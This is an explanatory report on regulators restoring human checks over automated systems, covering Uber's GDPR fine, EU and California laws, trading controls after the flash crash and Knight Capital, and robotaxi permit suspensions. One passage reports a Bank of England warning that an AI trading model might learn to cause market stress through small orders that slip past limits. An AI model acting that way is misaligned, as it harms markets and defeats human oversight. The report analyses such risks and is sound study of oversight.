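Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. According to Sterling, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it closed none of these accounts permanently without human review. It also denied the finding on low ratings, saying it had never automated any permanent deactivations. It said few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also said that the case concerns old practices, and that its current policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

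Uber and the regulator contradict each other on whether automated systems alone permanently closed drivers' accounts. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" closed accounts this way, which would imply that it once did. That may only be a loose paraphrase, and Sterling reports Uber's denial more directly. The Amsterdam ruling is a reason for caution about Uber's version, because Uber had also told that court that people made the final decision. But that case was about fraud, so it doesn't prove what happened to drivers with low ratings.

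The figure of 126 is a fair point about scale, but it covers only one year and one kind of account closure and excludes temporary suspensions. The French complaint alone represented more than 126 people.

Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve, who mention no outcome as of 4 November 2026. It is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. The amount of the latest fine may well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge, and a Luxembourg court has sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. A court could also reduce Uber's fine but uphold the finding about Article 22, which would matter more for human checks than the amount.

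### The Platform Work Directive

Drivers who rely on Article 22 must prove that software alone made the decision, which is difficult when all they see is a message on a phone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, avoids this problem by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account. Platforms cannot get around this requirement by obtaining the worker's consent or claiming that automation is necessary for the contract. The rule protects the genuinely self-employed as well as employees.

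The directive also requires platforms to have enough people doing this work, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This protects them from competitive pressure, since a manager who wants cases closed quickly has reason to get rid of a reviewer who keeps overriding the software. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers. The National Law Review, a legal news site, notes that this goes beyond what the EU's AI Act requires.

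A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive therefore combines an approval rule with review on request. It doesn't specify how closely the person who "takes" the decision must examine it, so a platform could try to comply by having someone click to approve. Judges would probably ask the same questions about that person as the Amsterdam court did about Uber's risk team.

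EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Late in November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

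Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are stalling because they think Brussels may soften the directive. The EU had loosened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in the year, and employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is less concerned about the delay, at least in countries with recent or coming elections such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. But Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that she worries the Czech government may use the new law to reduce workers' protections elsewhere. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers. Until the other 23 states finish putting the directive into law, most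 of Europe's drivers depend on Article 22 and whatever their national law already provides.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a bill to regulate automated dismissal in 2025, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it was too broad and would impose notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a successor with the same name, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

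The new law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to the National Law Review, a human reviewer must evaluate the system's output and corroborate it with other information, such as personnel records or performance evaluations. If the reviewer cannot verify an output independently, the employer may not use the system. Employers must tell employees when an automated system played a part in the decision, and employees can ask for a description of the data it used about them.

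California's SB 947 defines the reviewer's task more specifically than either European law. Article 22 leaves the meaning of involvement to regulators and courts, and the directive concentrates on who the reviewer is and what powers that person has. Under SB 947, the reviewer must corroborate the system's output, and someone who agrees with a fraud score because it is high has not done so. The law would therefore rule out perfunctory reviews that a rule requiring only human approval might allow. It could also prevent employers from using an accurate system whose output nobody can check, and they are likely to complain about that as software improves.

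The European directive also reaches further in whom it covers. SB 947 regulates employers, but Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, lets ride-hailing companies in California treat their drivers as independent contractors. If SB 947 covers only employees, it may do little for the state's Uber drivers. Proposition 22 gives them a right to appeal against termination but does not guarantee that a person will review their case before they are terminated.

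### What changes when the operator has competitors

*Gradual Disempowerment* argued that a firm which insists on human oversight loses business to firms that don't. Article 22 weakens this argument because it binds competitors too. Ola and Uber lost in the same court on the same day, and in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even when they were sick or on strike. A platform may still gain by skipping human review until it is caught, but it can't skip review openly.

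Foreign competition matters less than usual for ride-hailing, because the driver has to be where the passenger is. American and Estonian companies operating in Paris face the same rule, and a company that operates only in Texas can't undercut them. The directive also covers translation work, which is much more exposed to foreign competition because a customer can buy the same service from a platform whose translators all live outside the EU. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work that could reduce this exposure if enough countries ratify it.

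A rule that treats every company alike can still cause rivalry between governments, because the country whose companies pay most of the fines may see it as a trade barrier. President Trump has criticised European fines on American technology companies, and in April 2026 a State Department official called them the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU.

Human review of account closures also cost Uber little. At an hour each, the 126 closures for low ratings in 2021 would have taken one person a little over three weeks. There were presumably more fraud suspensions, and speed matters more when someone may be cheating passengers, but no published figure shows what reviewing them would cost. Uber still automates the decisions its business depends on from second to second, matching drivers with passengers and setting fares. The Amsterdam court asked for an explanation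 of those decisions but did not require a person to approve each fare. Uber's case shows that a company can remain competitive while people check a rare decision that can wait a day. It is little evidence of whether a company could do the same with decisions that must be both frequent and fast.

The fine came eight years after the conduct began and six years after the French complaint. The one-stop shop contributed to the delay, because the Dutch regulator had to investigate a complaint from Paris and then reach a decision that other European regulators could accept. Drivers get nothing from the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is still preparing a class action for compensation. Michigan's victims also waited years for a settlement, but Uber's automatic decisions continued for about four years, more than twice as long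 as Michigan's.

Uber apparently changed its practice in 2022, after the Dutch authority had begun investigating but before it imposed a fine or the appeal court ruled. Michigan and Australia also stopped before a court ordered them to. The investigation and the lawsuits probably pushed Uber to act, but it may have had its own reasons, and a purely voluntary change would not count as a reversal. By Uber's account, the human check has lasted about four years. Nobody outside the company has published how often its reviewers disagree with the software. The legal basis for the check may change, because the Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22.

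## Trading algorithms after the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Uber can have a person look at an account closure because closures are rare and can wait a day, but stock orders are frequent and urgent. By 2010 software was sending them to American exchanges in thousandths or even millionths of a second, and firms competed on speed. Regulators still imposed binding controls on the software and have kept them for more than a decade. Most of these controls don't involve human approval, and failures in 2010 and 2012 help explain why.

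### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited version of their summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company could have used an intermediary or had staff enter the orders by hand, but it chose an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price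 or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm aims to sell 900, or 9%, in the next. If the buyers then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the algorithm aims to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers want to keep them.

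Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells constantly but rarely holds much for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them. With too few other buyers around, they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Meanwhile, the fund's algorithm sped up as volume rose. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

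At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate on behalf of the exchange's operator, CME, that the software did this because the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second and the gap between the best buying and selling prices had reached 26 times its usual size for less than a millisecond. During the pause some sellers held back and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm went on selling until about 2:51. The pause therefore seems to have stopped the spiral, though prices might have turned anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going on, and nobody had to approve the restart.

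People had a larger part in what happened next. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had built pauses into their systems so that staff could assess the situation before trading resumed. Staff saw prices falling everywhere and wondered whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others switched to trading by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each firm's human check worked roughly as intended, but so many firms withdrew at once that there was hardly anyone left to trade with. Orders to sell at any price were filled at a penny a share, against placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honor, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share.

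Most prices were back to normal by 3:00 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. People overturned what the machines had done, as the British authorities did with exam grades, but hours later. Traders complained that they hadn't known which trades would stand, and in September the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling them, which left less to judgment.

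The cause of the flash crash is still disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, using records of individual E-Mini transactions, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. That suggests the software was trading as usual in a market that couldn't absorb it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

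### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had a simpler cause. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces it to a software update in late July 2012 for Knight's router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

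The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested the function. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, the function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when the customers' orders were complete.

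In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's router averaged about 1,480 trades a second for 45 minutes. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to approve each trade, Knight would have needed almost 15,000 reviewers working at once. They might well have approved most of the trades, because the problem was the total, and a single purchase of about 100 shares, the average size, looks ordinary.

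Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent them 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen didn't show limits, raise alarms or block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

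Staff then tried to repair the software while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there too. Nobody had given them rules on when to disconnect the router from the market, so within the same 45 minutes they had to find the fault, decide how to fix it and work out what they were authorized to do.

The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, so a colleague had ample time to check the eight servers. Once the failure began on 1 August, a person could hardly have stopped it.

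### The market access rule

In January 2010, before either failure, the SEC proposed the rule that Knight later broke. It did so because brokers were letting customers trade under the broker's identity without passing orders through the broker's systems. Some brokers applied no checks at all, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule that November, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

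The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. These are orders that would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. The broker must run these controls itself, with limited exceptions, and can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful.

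The rules give people a peripheral role. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it.

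Knight's case shows that a firm can complete the annual paperwork without establishing that its controls are adequate. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed.

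A limit on the firm's total exposure, linked to the router, would have stopped the orders even if no one had noticed the problem. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, and by then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

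### Pauses, price bands and the kill function

The SEC responded to the flash crash within five weeks. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 stock paused for five minutes on all American exchanges if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In September the SEC extended the scheme to about 1,000 large companies and some funds.

The pauses took effect only after a price had moved, so price bands called limit up-limit down replaced them from 2013. The exchanges set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies, and reject trades outside it. If the average is $100, a 5% band stops anyone from selling below $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The SEC made the scheme permanent in 2019.

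European rules require more human involvement. Under the MiFID II directive and its technical rules, which have applied since January 2018, a trading firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on any exchange. The trader responsible for an algorithm and the firm's risk staff must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. A person designated by senior management must authorize an algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially changes it. After a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, the system must switch off until a staff member turns it back on.

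The European measures include real human checks. In Baum and Laux's terms, the trader with the kill function is a switch, and the person who authorizes the algorithm is a gate. The gate applies to the software, however, and no one reviews the individual trades. Speed accounts for this difference. A firm may update an algorithm every few weeks, which gives a person time to read a test report and refuse, but nobody can review 1,480 trades a second.

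People set credit limits, price bands and automatic pauses, and machines apply them. Under the American rule, people review the limits once a year, but a year is a long interval when 45 minutes of faulty orders can cost $460 million. Pauses are harder to classify because a five-minute pause, unlike the five-second pause of 2010, gives staff time to read the news, check their data and cancel orders, but trading resumes whether or not they do.

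None of the rules brought back the trader who decided on each purchase and sale before automation. By the strict definition, the American measures are mostly a substitute for a reversal, while the European ones restore a check at a different point.

### August 2015 and March 2020

In *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the flash crash. A sell-off driven by fears about China's economy had spread around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the largest S&P 500 index fund had fallen more than 5% before trading opened, and that the E-Mini had dropped as far as its own limit allowed.

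The bands and pauses then made some prices harder to establish. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares but trades as a single share, so traders value it by adding up the prices of the shares in the basket. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards meant to prevent a collapse kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange that morning. Some of the delay came from market makers on that exchange, who open a share by hand when its price has moved a long way overnight. Without those prices, traders had to guess what a fund was worth, and some funds fell through their bands.

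There were 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. That is an average of more than three each, so a typical halted fund reopened and then had to stop again. Delayed openings can't fully explain the price swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. Still, about 80% of exchange-traded products never halted.

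After August 2015 most of the industry wanted to change the bands. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* mentions a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the bands should change but not on how to change them. The man whose firm ran the survey thought fewer halts would let supply and demand work better. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* cites August 24 as a reason to strengthen the system, but credits the existing controls with improving it. All of these parties had money at stake, yet the argument was about how to design the limits. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

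The circuit breakers that stop the whole market are older than the flash crash and had tripped only once, in 1997, according to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020). They didn't trip on 6 May 2010 because the indexes didn't fall far enough. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they tripped four times, halting trading for 15 minutes each time. A World Federation of Exchanges study, reported by Markets Media, found that these halts eased the pressure on the market. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the breakers, so its finding calls for some caution. How far prices would have fallen without a halt is also hard to estimate, since no comparable market kept trading at the time.

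### The rules and AI since 2025

In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the market access rule's record-keeping requirements, with no new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). This routine request shows that the rule was still in force 14 years after brokers first had to comply.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a sufficiently autonomous AI trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to cause that stress. In June, however, the SEC withdrew a related 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software on their customers.

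The existing controls apply to an AI model as they do to any other program, because they act on orders however the software produced them. A capital limit would stop a runaway model as it would have stopped Knight's router. It would do much less against the kind of model the Bank of England worried about, one that could move prices with a series of small, ordinary-looking orders that never reach a limit. Firms' staff would have to catch that afterwards by looking for manipulative patterns in completed trades. The EU's authorization step might also help, but only if the person who signs can predict from tests how the model will behave, which was easier with an algorithm that sold 9% of the last minute's volume.

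### Why competition has not worn the controls down

Filtering orders takes time, and the SEC noted that customers bypassed brokers' systems partly to trade faster. A broker that added filters on its own would have risked losing customers to brokers that didn't. The SEC said it applied the rule to every broker on every American exchange partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage (moving business to wherever the rules are weakest). Nearly all of the 47 letters it received supported the rule's aim, though several asked for changes.

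Foreign competition matters less here than the speed of international finance suggests. A hedge fund in London or Singapore that wants to buy shares on an American exchange must use a broker covered by the rule. It could trade in another country's market, but that market may not offer the same shares or as many buyers.

Trading firms also bear much of the cost of their own errors, which wasn't true of Uber or the Australian government. Knight's losses probably gave firms a stronger reason to adopt pre-trade limits than the SEC's rules did. But self-interest hadn't made Knight careful enough. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened, and it fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

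The controls have probably lasted mainly because they are nearly as fast as the trading they restrict. If the SEC had required a trader to approve every order, high-speed trading would have ended or moved abroad, and the industry would have fought the rule hard. The controls' survival is evidence against the idea that competition defeats every binding rule. But it is consistent with the narrower claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people lose their place in decisions that machines make faster, since people did not go back to approving individual trades even after the flash crash and the Knight Capital failure.

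People can still stop trading algorithms, but they depend on the automatic limits to make that power useful. If an alert had arrived five seconds after Knight's router began trading, about 7,400 trades would already have gone through, even if a trader had pressed the kill button immediately.

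## Robotaxi permits suspended in California and China

Regulators can restore a human check on robotaxis (taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat) by requiring a driver. A person at the wheel of a self-driving car can often see trouble coming and brake, whereas nobody can approve 1,480 trades a second. Since 2023, authorities in California and China have suspended, frozen or restricted robotaxi permits at least four times, three of them within about a month of the incident that prompted the action.

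### Cruise and the missing footage

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then set off again with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars.

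According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns*, Cruise said the car moved the second time because it had detected a collision and was trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash because a stopped car blocks traffic, but not when someone is under the car. A human driver would probably have got out to look before moving.

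DMV officials met Cruise the next day. The video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October. Cruise denied withholding any video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run a driverless service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the permit for driverless testing, reasoning in a companion order that the test cars might handle an accident just as badly (California DMV, 2023).

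Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all its driverless cars in San Francisco, the public broadcaster KQED reported. It soon stopped them in other states too. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) still allowed the company to test with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, a safety driver is a switch. The state also had plenty of fallback capacity, because Cruise's passengers could go back to ordinary taxis, Uber or Lyft. Removing a small fleet from a city full of human drivers is much easier than replacing the officers who once checked Australian welfare debts.

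The DMV had been under growing pressure for months. In August 2023 another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, let Cruise and its rival Waymo expand in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Later that month a Cruise car got in the way of a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt in the resulting crash. The DMV opened an investigation and said Cruise would reduce its fleet. Emergency crews complained that robotaxis kept obstructing them. Unions and city leaders happened to be holding rallies against the cars on the day of the suspension. They were also angry with Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing a bill to require human safety drivers in heavy driverless trucks. He had said when he vetoed it that he trusted the DMV to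 regulate the industry.

For more than a year, GM executives said Cruise's robotaxis would soon be back (Mathews, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding them, citing the time and expense of building the business and "an increasingly competitive market" (Fortune, 2024). GM had lost billions on Cruise, so it might have given up even without the suspension. But Cruise lost a year while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept carrying passengers. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, Cruise lost both driverless permits and Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit.

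### How permit power works

Driverless cars are illegal on California's public roads unless the DMV permits them, so the DMV can stop a fleet by withdrawing permission. Michigan's claimants and Uber's drivers were in a weaker position, because the software that harmed them could run until somebody stopped it or proved that it broke the law.

Under the California DMV's regulations, revised in April 2026, the department can suspend a permit immediately if it decides that the cars pose an imminent hazard or that the company has misrepresented their safety. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime, and at the hearing the company must show why it shouldn't continue. Under the 2023 order, police could impound any Cruise car that kept operating without a permit.

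This is quicker than a court case for several reasons. The DMV needs to show only a danger, whereas a court usually has to find that someone broke the law. It also acts first and hears the company afterwards, so delay hurts the company. While the Dutch authority investigated Uber, the software could go on suspending drivers, and Uber lost nothing by waiting. Cruise lost business every day until it could satisfy the DMV. Its permits lasted 22 days after the collision and 11 after the DMV received the full video, whereas Uber's fine came six years after the first complaint. (Aviation regulators have similar powers, which they used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.)

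The DMV can also make mistakes when it acts this fast. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the main reasons for refusing or revoking a permit. The hearing takes place before the DMV's director or an employee the director chooses, so at first the company is asking the agency to overrule itself. A company that has done nothing wrong could lose weeks of business.

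A regulator's power over permits also depends on finding out what happened, and in Cruise's case the DMV almost failed to find out. The 2026 rules give it more information. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours. Companies must also report every quarter on cars that have become stuck.

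The revision also gave the DMV milder measures. The department can now limit a company's fleet size or where, when and in what weather its cars operate. It can also require a test driver or support worker in the car, restoring a human check without taking the car off the road. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). While tightening these controls, the revision opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

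### The Wuhan stall and the frozen permits

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the streets of Wuhan, a large city in central China. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Police said the probable cause was a system fault.

Stopping is often the safest response to a fault in a single car, but when a whole fleet has the same fault, the stopped cars block city streets. A hundred cars that depend on the same system can fail at the same moment, which almost never happens with a hundred human drivers. This shared dependence also helps explain why regulators treat an incident involving one car as a warning about the whole fleet.

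Most of what is known about the official response comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, published in April, was the first report. They said three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their programs. Regulators also stopped issuing permits, so companies couldn't add cars, start test projects or move into new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended during the investigation. The ministries and Baidu didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

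A freeze on new permits doesn't restore a human check on cars that are already running. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said on the record that their services were operating normally. Only Wuhan's cars came off the streets, which was a withdrawal in the sense used for Michigan and Australia, while the rest of the country had a pause in growth.

In July Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed people, that regulators had finished an industry-wide review in late June and were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had lowered the barriers to entry. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Baidu's cars since early July, and some of the cars had safety drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The videos suggest that safety drivers had returned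 to part of the fleet, but they don't show whether the authorities required this, how many cars had drivers, or how long the drivers stayed.

Chinese regulators had frozen permits once before, for a different reason. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested because they feared Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators stopped issuing permits late that year to calm the protesters, and resumed early in 2025. Because the complaint was about jobs, Baidu had no fault to repair and did not have to prove anything.

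Both of Bloomberg's 2026 reports mention rivalry with the United States. The April report says Beijing was weighing safety and public anger over lost jobs against its wish to develop Chinese companies that can compete with American ones. The July report presents the return of permits as a sign that the government was again putting advanced technology first. Neither report quotes an official who gave rivalry as the reason, so this is the reporters' interpretation.

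The Chinese freeze shows that a government can hold back an industry while a foreign rival pushes ahead, at least for about three months. It is less clear why the freeze ended. Three months could be enough for a real safety review, but it is also about as long as an impatient government might wait. As of July, neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause of the stall, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had fixed it.

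### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger posted on X that his car had swerved around trucks and sped away from the police, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

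Waymo stopped its freeway rides the next day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, lists two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might treat a gap between the cones as the safest way past a truck.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. (Some reports give the date as May, but Waymo's May recall concerned flooded roads.) The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo finished installing on 29 June. Freeway rides resumed on 30 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo made all these decisions itself, so the pause in freeway rides was not a reversal under the definition used here.

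On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the incidents happened even though Waymo had made corrections after the similar ones in May. Twice that year Waymo had restricted its cars, decided that the problem was under control, and returned them to service, and they had made similar mistakes again.

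The DMV's authority covers only California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that Waymo had no remedy yet for the closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless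 vehicles. As of early December, there had been no report that California had lifted the ban.

### What the safety record says about the ban

Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, and Waymo has a strong argument that its cars are safer than the drivers they replace. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. If those figures are right, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could lead to more injuries than it prevents.

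These are the company's own figures, and comparing them fairly with human drivers' records is hard. Waymo's cars drive in selected cities, mostly on city streets, so they should be compared with people driving on similar roads. Drivers also don't report every minor crash, which makes people look safer than they are. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Both can be true if mileage grows faster than crashes. The newspaper also describes the cars as relatively safe and says they cause few significant injuries. But the falling rate compares Waymo only with its own past, so it doesn't test the company's claim to be better than people.

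Critics have used weaker numbers. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, counts 572 crashes involving driverless cars in California up to 19 November, 536 of which involved Waymo. Waymo operates far more driverless taxis there than anyone else, so it would have the most crashes even if its cars were the safest.

The overall safety record is also weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo had offered rides for less than a year in total. At the launch, one of its engineers said that crashes are more severe at higher speeds (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A car that drives fast through a construction zone endangers people on foot, and a near miss doesn't appear in crash statistics. The DMV could reasonably accept that Waymo is safer on average and still keep its cars away from a place where they keep making the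 same mistake.

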